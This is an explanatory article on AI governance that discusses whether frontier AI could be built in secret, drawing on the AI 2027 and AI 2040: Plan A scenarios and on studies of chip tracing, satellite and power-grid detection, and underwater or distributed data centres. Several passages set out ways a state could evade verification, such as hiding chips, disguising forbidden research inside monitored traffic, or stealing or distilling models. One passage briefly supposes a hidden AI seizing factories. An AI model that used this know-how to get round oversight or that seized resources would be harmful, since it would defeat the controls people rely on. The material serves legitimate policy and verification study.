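# Could advanced AI be developed in secret, and how would governments and the economy respond?

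## The three questions and how they are linked

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these systems in data centres with many thousands of specialised chips. Three unsettled questions come up repeatedly when people try to work out in detail where this will lead. The first is whether somebody could develop frontier AI in secret. The second is how a country's institutions would respond to AI far more powerful than today's. The third, an economic question, is how much progress each extra unit of research and investment produces, and therefore how fast AI will improve.

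The answers depend on one another. A secret project has to work with less computing power, computing power determines how fast research moves, and a government can act only on what it knows about.

### Two kinds of hiding

A covert project is an effort to develop frontier AI that its owners hide from people who are entitled to oversee it or are trying to. The term covers two quite different situations.

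A state may hide a project from other states, usually in breach of an agreement. For example, two governments might promise to limit AI development, and one might continue it in secret with chips kept in an undeclared building. The other government then needs verification, which means checking, without relying on a party's word, that it is keeping to a rule or agreement. It can send inspectors if the agreement allows them. It can also use its own intelligence tools, such as satellites and intercepted signals, which arms-control specialists call national technical means. Either way, it is looking for physical things such as chips, buildings and power lines.

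A company, on the other hand, may hide what it has from its own government and the public. Outsiders can easily find the data centre, which may well have been in the newspapers, but they don't know about the model inside it. Companies use AI models for their own work, whether or not they ever release them, a practice called internal deployment. In June 2026, Shakeel Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, in the newsletter Transformer, quoted the policy commentator Dave Kasten as saying that the AI company Anthropic had its Mythos model in internal use about a month before the US government knew of it. This kind of secrecy may break no rule, and satellites can't detect it. The natural remedies are legal, such as duties to report and protection for staff who speak up.

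### Compute and the speed of progress

Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems. Chips differ greatly in performance, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. For instance, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute.

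An AI company uses its compute to train models, run experiments, and run finished models for customers or its own staff. Training is the long computation that produces a model, while experiments are mostly smaller runs in which researchers try out new methods before committing to them. This split matters for oversight because an inspector can count the chips in a building far more easily than find out what they are computing, and a company can move many of the same chips from serving customers to research. Distributed training also makes oversight harder because developers train one model across many separate sites, and small sites are harder to notice than one large data centre.

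Better AI comes from more compute and from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same capability for less compute. The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of current progress to better methods. The two sources present very different problems for anyone trying to stop a hidden project, because chips have to be made and shipped, while methods are information and can leak.

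AI R&D automation is the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produces better AI. *AI 2027* expresses its effect as a multiplier on algorithmic progress. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week with AI's help as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier is relative to the speed of human research, so a higher multiplier also means reaching the limits of that research sooner. *AI 2027* gives the example of human researchers who have been halving the cost of training a certain model every year. At a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but if human research would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, the automated research would run into them after 18 to 37 days.

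Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff that speeds itself up because better AI does AI research faster. The idea is about sixty years old. The British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design still better machines (reprinted in Writing About Our Generation's *An Intelligence Explosion*).

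Good's argument leaves out how hard the next improvement is to find. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast, includes two opposing effects. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but AI gets better at "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the one before; otherwise, progress slows down again. Economists summarize a similar balance in one number, the returns to research (r), which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

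A compute bottleneck may also limit the speed of research, because AI researchers, however many there are, have to share the same chips to run experiments. In the group's simulations, getting from AI that fully automates AI research to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) sometimes takes months. In other runs, the acceleration dies down until more compute is available.

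### Where the questions come from

*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, appeared in April 2025. It was the first major release of the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit directed by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher. According to the project's *About Us* page, the writing drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis in assigned roles.

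All three questions appear in the story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates more and more of its own research and keeps its best model for internal use, and only a few dozen US officials know what it can do. The president's staff consider nationalising the company but settle for extra security requirements, which come too late to stop Chinese spies from stealing the model. The dates in the later chapters depend on how much automated research speeds up further research. *AI 2027* describes that pace as roughly a median guess and says events could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster. But in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text for general readers, places the story nearer to an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

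The group's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out on 9 July 2026 and has a different purpose. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the post that announced it, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. As Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. They then limit how capable AI can become and raise that limit together. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the most capable humans while researchers, many of them AIs, work on making more powerful systems safe.

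The scenario assumes that the American government is wise, but everyone else has to behave believably, which includes cheating when it benefits them. In an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo defended this method, which he called "scenario scrutiny", by arguing that many ambitious plans prove unworkable once somebody works through what carrying them out would involve. That is a fair case for writing scenarios, since a contradiction in a plan is easier to find in a detailed story than in a list of principles, but it has no bearing on whether governments will adopt the plan. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that its authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance.

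The day after publication, co-author Thomas Larsen posted *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work* (2026), a list of topics the group wanted help with. The list includes covert projects, because team members had different intuitions about them and remained substantially uncertain. It also includes US domestic governance, which Larsen calls a social and political matter outside the team's expertise. On economics, Larsen writes, "We aren't economists", and describes a field split between mainstream economists, who expect growth to continue at about 3 percent a year, and people like Larsen, who expect superhuman AI to produce explosive growth. Larsen says few researchers have worked on the possibilities between these two views.

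A year before Larsen's list, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on AI risk since 2000, published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda of about 400 items. Several of them closely match Larsen's topics. One is the "breakout time" of a state that decides to cheat, meaning how long it would need to build a covert data centre or start secret chip production. Another is whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so, and under what legal powers. A third is how much algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments.

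Both groups want AI development slowed, and MIRI's team thinks the present course is likely to lead to human extinction. Their choice of questions reflects these views. Someone more worried about lost growth, or about the powers that inspection would give governments, would have chosen somewhat different questions. But these uncertainties matter to that person too, because a badly verified agreement is undesirable from anyone's point of view.

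### How secrecy, speed and government response connect

Whether advanced AI could be developed in secret depends first on whether governments can find the chips. The MIRI agenda gives the standard reasons why governments could control AI through compute: advanced training needs many chips, large numbers of chips are detectable, chips are easy to count, and the supply chain is concentrated. Alexander adds that most AI chips sit in giant data centres that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and that governments could trace many of the others through sales records. Plan A estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. A secret project would have to use some of the rest.

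Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. A takeoff that would last one year with full compute would then last six. If the same ratio held for a second tenfold cut, which nobody has measured, a project with a hundredth of the compute would need 36 years. These figures don't account for better methods leaking in from outside projects, which would shorten that time. They also rest on a modeller's judgement with little experimental evidence, and Larsen says that estimates of how well any control on compute would work depend centrally on them.

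The visibility of AI development determines when governments act, and the speed of progress determines how much a delay matters. If governments learn about a new model a month late, they lose a sixth of the time available in a six-month takeoff, but less than 1% in a ten-year one. Visibility also affects how states can restrain each other. Under the heading "Threat of Sabotage", the MIRI agenda discusses how rival powers might hold each other back by threatening to disrupt any project that gets too far ahead. The threat works only while each can see what the other is doing, so security good enough to keep spies out would weaken it, even though that security also protects the model from theft.

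A company that conceals a model from its own government does not have to hide its chips, so secrecy does not reduce its compute and need not slow it down. The argument that a covert project must be slow therefore applies to states that cheat on an agreement, but not to a leading company that keeps a model secret.

The first link may weaken over time, even for states. If algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute that a dangerous system needs, a stock of chips that is too small now may be enough years later. Alexander thinks that agreements that do not rely on trust become impossible once academic-grade hardware is sufficient for such a system. Countries may also learn to make advanced chips outside the supply chain that inspectors now watch.

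Spending on AI affects both the prospects of a secret project and how governments respond. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts this year's spending on compute clusters by the largest American technology companies at some $670 billion, about 2 percent of US GDP, and worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion. Spending on this scale enlarges the open projects that a secret one would have to catch up with. It also gives industry a lot to lose from regulation. Larsen expects governments to face tens of trillions of dollars' worth of economic pressure not to regulate AI, and immense public pressure to regulate it.

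### The position in December 2026

Two years ago, most of this concerned only specialists. Since then, AI agents have taken over much of programming, and the companies that build them use them to speed up their own research. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates for full automation of coding three to five years later. It began moving them earlier again in the spring, and in November 2026 it headed an update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Building that capacity would require answers to all three questions soon.

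Direct evidence is scarce because a well-hidden project leaves no public record and nobody has yet observed a takeoff from start to finish. Modellers can calculate how far a hidden project would get under stated assumptions about chips and research speed, which at least shows which assumptions matter most. Detection studies estimate what a satellite or an inspector could pick up from a site of a given size. That is largely an engineering question, though detection also depends on whether anyone looks in the right place. There are historical cases of governments concealing weapons programmes and traders smuggling chips, but the record omits programmes that nobody ever found.

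Published documents and leaks sometimes show both when a company was using a model and when outsiders heard of it, so researchers can measure the delay for models that eventually came to light. Statutes and executive orders set out what officials may demand, but it is harder to learn whether officials would use those powers under pressure. The closest evidence comes from exercises in which volunteers play ministers and from polls that ask voters about hypothetical events. Growth theorists can state exactly the conditions under which research would become self-reinforcing, but only data can show whether those conditions hold, and economic statistics arrive months after the events they describe.

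## Scenario models of a hidden state project

The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects for *AI 2040: Plan A* estimates how much compute China could divert by cheating in one particular way. In this scenario, China begins setting chips aside a year before the agreement starts, hides them from inspectors, and uses them to develop AI beyond the agreed limit. According to a passage that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's list of further work, such an effort could gather between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent interval) by the start of the deal "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation".

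The estimate assumes that the Chinese effort is competent and that the US carries out the plan's policies competently. A careless US government would let more chips through. The word "unambiguous" also matters, because the US might have good reason to think something was wrong and still lack the proof it would want before ending an agreement.

### Chips set aside before the deal

The year before the deal matters because a state that planned to cheat would have to collect most of its hardware before the deal took effect. Only a few factories make AI chips, including those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the US and SMIC in China. Under the plan, Astral Codex Ten explains, auditors in those factories make sure that every new chip goes to a licensed data centre, which makes diversion much harder.

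The team and its readers mention several sizes for this hoard, which are easy to confuse. The table compares them with the scenario's world total of roughly 200 million H100e at the start of 2029.

| Figure | H100e | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Hidden project in the story | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median estimate | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| High end of the interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
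| Chips the two governments fail to trace (Astral Codex Ten) | 3 million | 1.5% |

A team member told a reader that the median of 1.5 million is "before accounting for detection". It apparently describes what China could set aside and leaves out the chance that someone later finds the project. Alexander's 1.5 percent is a worst case in which China hides everything the tracing misses. The shares also depend on the date, since the world's stock is growing quickly. 1.5 million would be less than 0.4 percent of a stock of 400 million H100e.

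The hidden project in the story has only a third as many chips as the team's median estimate, which makes it a weaker opponent than the team's own central case. Larsen estimates that a tenfold cut in compute makes research six times slower, which implies that a project with three times as many chips would move more than twice as fast. A hoard as large as the story's 500,000 H100e is plausible, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had already brought more than that into China by the end of 2025. However, chips that got past American export controls might still be found in a later joint count.

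### Chips made in secret

In the discussion thread where the AI Futures Project answered questions about the scenario, one critic wrote that, as they understood it, most AI chips break after about five years of use. If that is right, a project lasting more than ten years would have to replace its hardware at least twice while auditors were watching the factories. The 0.1 to 1.4 percent interval covers only diverted chips, so any chips made in a secret factory would be additional.

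A secret chip factory is a far bigger undertaking than a secret warehouse. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits with light of very short wavelength and which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Another participant in the thread cited a Reuters report that former ASML engineers had completed a prototype of such a machine in 2025, in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, so the project did not stay secret. The prototype had not yet produced working chips, and the Chinese government was aiming for 2028. The participant estimated that China has been trying since about 2019, with state money and experienced engineers, and still needs several years. The machine is also only one part of a process with thousands of steps.

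### A site and its staff

The story places the Chinese programme under a hydroelectric dam, according to an essay on the plan from Algorism, a website that proposes standards of conduct for people and AI systems. The dam was presumably chosen for its electricity. Half a million H100 chips, rated at 700 watts each, would draw 350 megawatts before cooling, and a dam could supply that without new power lines that a satellite could photograph.

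A cheating state could also spread its chips over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers this under a treaty MIRI designed and concludes that it would involve too many people to stay secret. The training would need tens of thousands of nodes, and technicians would have to visit each one to set it up and maintain it. The treaty would let the US and China inspect sites they suspect. It would also reward and protect people who report secret operations, so the network's operators could not be sure that every technician would keep quiet. A single large site would need fewer people, but its discovery would end the programme.

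The project probably also becomes harder to sustain over time. One participant in the discussion thread expected untracked compute to shrink over the years, because new leaders and employees may change their minds or leak, and intelligence agencies keep looking for it.

The scenario also depends on inventions that do not exist yet. By 2040, both governments are very confident that there is no hidden project, because they have reliable lie detectors and AI that can audit a site without revealing its secrets. One author estimated a chance of about two-thirds that such lie detectors would be developed in a world that pauses AI at the level of top human experts. The team thinks somebody would very likely detect a project of 500,000 H100e even without these tools, but is less sure in that case.

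### How long the project would take

In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100e goes to AI research. A hidden project with 500,000 H100e therefore has 200 times less compute than all legal research combined. A comparison with a single company is more useful, because the project does not have to match all legal research at once. In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a 2026 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a team member wrote that a hidden project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal.

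This gap largely explains the story's dates. The pause takes full effect in early 2030, about a year before an unrestrained race would have produced superintelligence. One reader worked out that the hidden project would reach superintelligence only around 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years to do one year of work. The team answered that compute is a key driver of progress and that the project would have very little of it.

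Larsen's rule of thumb gives roughly the same result. A thirtyfold cut is equivalent to log₁₀ 30 ≈ 1.48 tenfold cuts. With a sixfold slowdown for each, one year of work takes about 14 years (6^1.48 ≈ 14). Larsen's 80 percent interval for the slowdown gives a range of 6 to 22 years.

Since that range extends well below ten years, a hidden project might be fast enough to succeed before 2040. Even so, the team gives only about a 10 percent chance that one reaches "top-expert-dominating AI", meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts, by then without being detected. The estimate is presumably low largely because of the risk of detection. The team sees a much higher chance, about 50 percent, that the deal itself dissolves or badly degrades by then.

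### Which inputs are data

Some of the inputs are based on records. Analysts know which factories make AI chips, have sales figures, and can count the large data centres, which hold about 99 percent of AI compute according to Rodriguez and Cox. The figure of 200 million H100e for 2029 is projected from such data.

The rest is mostly judgement. Nobody has measured how many chips a competent Chinese agency could divert under a hypothetical treaty, or how likely its employees would be to talk. The estimate of how much having less compute would slow the project is also a guess, but it is easier to improve. Larsen attributes most of its uncertainty to not knowing how fast AI software is improving now, which researchers could measure better.

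Larsen reported that the team members' intuitions differed, which is a reason to take the whole interval seriously and not just its middle. The two ends of the interval differ by a factor of 14, which by the same rule of thumb means a nearly eightfold difference in how long the project would take.

Detection also depends on officials' judgment. Algorism points out that somebody has to decide whether an anomaly in the compute count is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project. In its accounts of how the plan could fail, the monitoring often works but people explain away what it shows. Regulators, for example, defer too much to the companies they oversee. An estimate of the probability of detection that considers only instruments and informants would therefore be too high.

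### Published algorithms, stolen weights and copied answers

A hidden project would not have to do all its own research, because it could read the methods that Plan A requires AI companies to publish. Plan A accepts this but tries to limit how much there is to read. In the scenario, regulators hold back new algorithms, and most legal progress comes from adding compute. A team member explained, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't".

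A new architecture can be described in a paper, but a huge library of training tasks, or software tuned to particular hardware, is much harder to pass on. Larsen would like to find ways to reward research into algorithms that work well only at large scale, because such algorithms would help legal projects but be of little use to a small hidden one. The team also expects compulsory publication to discourage research into algorithms, since a company earns less from a discovery it has to share. That effect may be modest. According to a participant in the discussion thread, one of the authors conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

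A hidden project could also steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The project would avoid the cost of training, but would still need compute to run the model and do further experiments. Under the plan, the data centres have network connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. In the story, the two governments' consortium quickly becomes confident enough in such measures to resume scaling in January 2030. Larsen says the consortium could stay paused for longer if it had doubts, but that the plan depends to some extent on the parties eventually agreeing whether theft is possible.

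Current security is much weaker than that. According to a 2025 report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, today's top AI data centres are vulnerable to theft of their models, and the most advanced ones under construction are likely to be vulnerable too. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes state espionage organisations with more than 1,000 people, who can spend years combining hacking with recruited insiders and tampered hardware. Sella Nevo, the lead author of a RAND report on the problem, nevertheless thinks the highest of RAND's five security levels would protect a national AI project from a rival such as China. Adequate protection may therefore be possible, but the plan needs it within a few years.

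The remaining source is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A hidden project could do this without a break-in by posing as an ordinary customer, since Plan A intends its legal AIs to be available to everyone in the world. Plan A relies on companies to monitor how customers use the models, and argues that this would make it very hard for a covert project to use the best legal AIs for its own research unnoticed. But Larsen lists the lack of better bounds on the gains from distillation as one of the important gaps in the work. American companies already face the problem, and IFP, the think tank that published the report by Fist and colleagues, recommends that Congress and several federal agencies help them counter it.

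The better the legal models are, the more a hidden project can gain by stealing or copying them, and under Plan A they reach the level of top human experts by the mid-2030s. The 14-year calculation above doesn't account for theft or copying. A successful theft in 2036 could make up for many years of slow research.

### A breakthrough that needs little compute

The model assumes that progress needs a lot of compute. One reader challenged this by calculating that the median hoard of 1.5 million H100e could run the equivalent of more than a million human brains if its owners knew the right algorithm. The hoard can perform at least 1.5 million petaFLOP per second, where one petaFLOP is a million billion arithmetic operations, and the reader assumed that a brain needs about one petaFLOP per second. A commenter in the AI Futures Project thread, citing the researcher Steven Byrnes, thought that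 AI researchers who can communicate freely will probably discover and publish such an algorithm. Restrictions on giant data centres would then do little good.

A team member replied under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that sudden improvements that work with far less than frontier compute seem to be rare. The team member added that people have thought about brain-like designs for quite a while without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. An argument that Plan A greatly increases the effort going into the search would make the team member worry more, and the reply acknowledged that advances in neuroscience might make the search easier.

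The scenario itself contains such an argument. By the mid-2030s, it has at least millions of AIs at the level of top human experts working on science, presumably including neuroscience. Regulators would keep them away from forbidden algorithms as far as they could, but human researchers' track record is still a poor guide to a world like that. The reply is therefore more convincing for the first years of the deal than for the later ones.

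The commenter proposed restricting publication and keeping Chinese officials and researchers constantly present in American laboratories, and their American counterparts in Chinese ones. Another participant warned that if inspectors from both governments learned of a very efficient algorithm, each government could run it in secret, and the deal would survive only if both were too afraid of the result to try. The team was open to stricter rules if they had political support, but worried that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

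### Dry tinder

Plan A lets legal compute grow, so a hidden project's share of the total shrinks every year. Tom Davidson objects that this growth also creates a danger. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wooden structures.

Davidson uses the growth rates in the plan's supplement, where the compute stock grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and more slowly after that. Compute therefore increases roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, slightly less than Larsen's figure. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion would be 25 times faster than it would have been without the deal. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster. A takeoff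 that would have lasted a year would take two weeks in 2033 and about a day in 2040. A cheat could also almost immediately start using published algorithms that the consortium had banned.

The extreme figures are doubtful. A commenter on the forum copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take a fixed time, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result however much compute is available. Fitting a year of progress into a day would require finding a way around nearly every such delay immediately. But the plan's authors accept the basic point. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a race after a failed deal might start with ten or even a hundred times more compute and would therefore go faster.

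The objection also implies that a government might not need secret chips to cheat, because declared data centres would hold so much compute. It could misuse the legal chips for a few weeks and hide what they were computing. A participant in the discussion thread noted that, by the plan's own account, a cheat could disguise forbidden research inside monitored communications. The plan gives figures for how much compute inspectors can verify, but no comparable figures for disguised research.

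The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". The US puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada. Each side's chips also need regular encrypted permission from the other side to keep running. If either government catches the other cheating, it can cut off that permission and bomb the other's data centres.

Davidson doubts that this would be quick enough, since a delay of days in detecting the violation or destroying the chips could be fatal. An even greater worry is that the victim would decide not to act. Just as fear of retaliation deters a nuclear attack, China would hold back from destroying American data centres because the US would then destroy China's. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A president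 who took a few days to decide might act too late.

How much this counts against the plan depends on what would happen without the plan. For someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one is hardly worse. If a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, the plan could greatly increase the danger.

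### Capping compute instead of algorithms

Davidson leans towards the reverse policy, at least at first. Governments would ban new chip factories and additional compute but let AI improve slowly through better software. Larsen grants that a version of the plan that mainly limited compute would be easier to enforce.

One critic in the AI Futures Project thread used a hypothetical case to argue that regulators would struggle to stop a new training technique from spreading. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and academics notice that its model seems subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 employees and many unrelated complaints to handle. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. The critic doubted that such regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two, but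 was much more confident that governments could control chips and factories, which are physical objects.

Compute caps would, however, make hidden projects a bigger problem. Better software is likely to leak to them, and legal projects would no longer be increasing their lead in compute. Davidson suggests tighter security and favouring algorithms that work only at large scale. Companies could also design software and hardware together, so that the best software ran very inefficiently on a covert project's chips. Davidson is unsure which policy is safer, but would start by capping compute, because governments would find it far easier to add data centres later than to destroy existing ones.

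The critic wanted to go further and dismantle the chip supply chain, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. A team member replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage under Plan A, in which everyone would have powerful AI, but might give it a large one if everyone else had stopped. By 2040 the hidden project might have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient, and it might be a few years from automating AI research.

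The critic put the chance that spies would uncover such a project at over 70 percent. Even if the project succeeded, its AI would have to build robots and factories from scratch in a world where they would stand out, whereas under Plan A it could try to seize existing ones. The team has a model of AI progress and secret sites that is meant to cover such cases, but the team member did not think the answer was obvious either way.

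## What sensors and inspectors could find

How many chips a cheating state could keep depends on how well others can look for them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), by two researchers at the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, divides inspectors' work into three problems: stopping the owners of monitored chips from misusing them, making sure that newly made chips end up in monitored buildings, and finding hidden chips. The paper examines how each problem changes as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, as it will if algorithms keep improving.

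Koopmanschap and Barten think monitored chips remain controllable because inspectors know where they are and can, as a last resort, cut power to the whole building. New chips also remain fairly easy to track. Few factories make them, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, so governments could halt production if they lost track of it. Hidden chips are harder to find because smaller sites give off weaker signals and resemble far more ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

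They assume that strict enough rules would control misuse and new production, and they leave out legal and commercial obstacles. Their ranking of which problems become unmanageable first is therefore better supported than their claim that two of them are manageable. They also reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found much more about monitoring known chips than about finding hidden ones. If factory controls work, the search is mainly for chips set aside before the agreement began.

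### Owners without addresses

Public researchers already know who owns most AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

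Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal which building it is in. The facilities that Epoch AI has identified hold about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15 percent. Epoch AI was cataloguing only the largest sites, so a thorough search would find more. Still, a million missing chips would be about 5 percent of the total, more than three times the 1.5 percent that *AI 2040* expects two cooperating governments to miss.

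### What shows up from above

Satellites can be used to look for data centres without anyone's permission, and according to Koopmanschap and Barten they reliably detect those above about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100-equivalent chips draw. A data centre of that size is recognisable by its large chiller plants or rows of cooling towers, which are unusual for a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the US, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

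A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel. One with 100 fits in a shipping container, and its cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning. In a test, an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this single open study. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the owners of the data centres in the sample were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner who tried could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

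Searching a whole country is also harder than classifying a picture. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centres whose locations are unknown. In one of its two case studies, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image taken earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

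The other case is xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. Analysts who counted its cooling units estimated its power at 200 to 500 megawatts, a wide range given how well known the site is. The published figure is 300. Photographs also cannot show how many chips are inside or what they are computing.

### Under the sea

A data centre on the seabed would be out of sight. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could use one for a training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. A few small underwater data centres exist, including a commercial cluster off the Chinese island of Hainan, but one large enough for that run would draw 150 to 200 megawatts.

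Power and cooling turned out to be feasible. Repairs are the main obstacle. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Fixing a large cluster often means unplugging a part or cleaning a cable by hand, so a state would need either frequent visits by ship or a lot of spare equipment.

Inspectors would have their best chance during construction. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables such a site needs. Most of these ships carry transponders that outsiders can track. Few shipyards can build the pressure vessels, and those that can are visible from space. Once the site was running, heat-sensing satellites would probably pick up nothing, and an underwater microphone would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect it. The microphone would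 record a hum much like that of a wind farm or a ship's generator.

Teague and colleagues conclude that the sea is an unlikely choice because an ordinary-looking industrial building would be far easier to set up and maintain. If a state laid the cable before the agreement began, whether at sea or on land, nobody may have been watching.

### Training across many small sites

Companies usually train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange results after every step, which requires extremely fast connections. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and then the sites exchange their changes, average them, and repeat the process. They communicate much less often and can compress what they send, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough.

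Distributed training could let developers split a project that would need tens of megawatts in one place, enough for satellites to detect, across many sites that each use as much electricity as a medium-sized business. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling up, frontier training runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade.

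How far distributed training will scale is uncertain. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) presents a simulator of such training, developed at MIRI. The largest published distributed run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or arithmetic operations, while Rahman's largest case uses 10²⁶, about 200 times as many. The simulator's main efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and Rahman extrapolates them to up to 250 times as many copies. The conclusion that distributed training can exceed existing legal thresholds seems fairly safe, but the exact numbers of sites at the top of the range are not reliable.

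Spreading a run across many sites also raises its cost. In the simulator, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about three times as much over a 100-megabit connection as in one data centre. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over such connections would need 4,706 small sites and $3.8 billion of hardware. Rahman thinks that watching internet traffic would catch few projects. Chip registries, limits on the memory of unregistered machines, rewards for informants and conventional detective work look more promising. A registry is especially useful here because an inefficient project needs more chips, and it is harder to keep a larger number of chips unregistered.

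### A small site's electricity use

Even a small site needs power. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a November study from the Canary Institute, Parshall (2026) considers whether electricity records could reveal sites that satellites miss.

The study takes its definition of a small site from MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also forbid anyone to keep more computing power than that of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

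A server with eight H100 chips uses about 8 kilowatts in practice, so 16 chips use about 16 kilowatts. Parshall adds 60 percent for cooling, for a total of about 26 kilowatts, day and night. An average American household uses 1.2 kilowatts, so a hidden site in a house would use as much electricity as about 20 homes. It would probably also need a second air conditioner running all winter. Parshall therefore rules out residential meters and looks at businesses.

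Many businesses use that much power. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the US average more than 25 kilowatts. Most are busy by day and quiet at night, so their average use is about half their peak. But a training site uses nearly the same amount of power all the time. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had an average above 90 percent of their peak in a typical month. Inspectors could visit every building with such steady use, so a training site with its own meter would be fairly easy to find.

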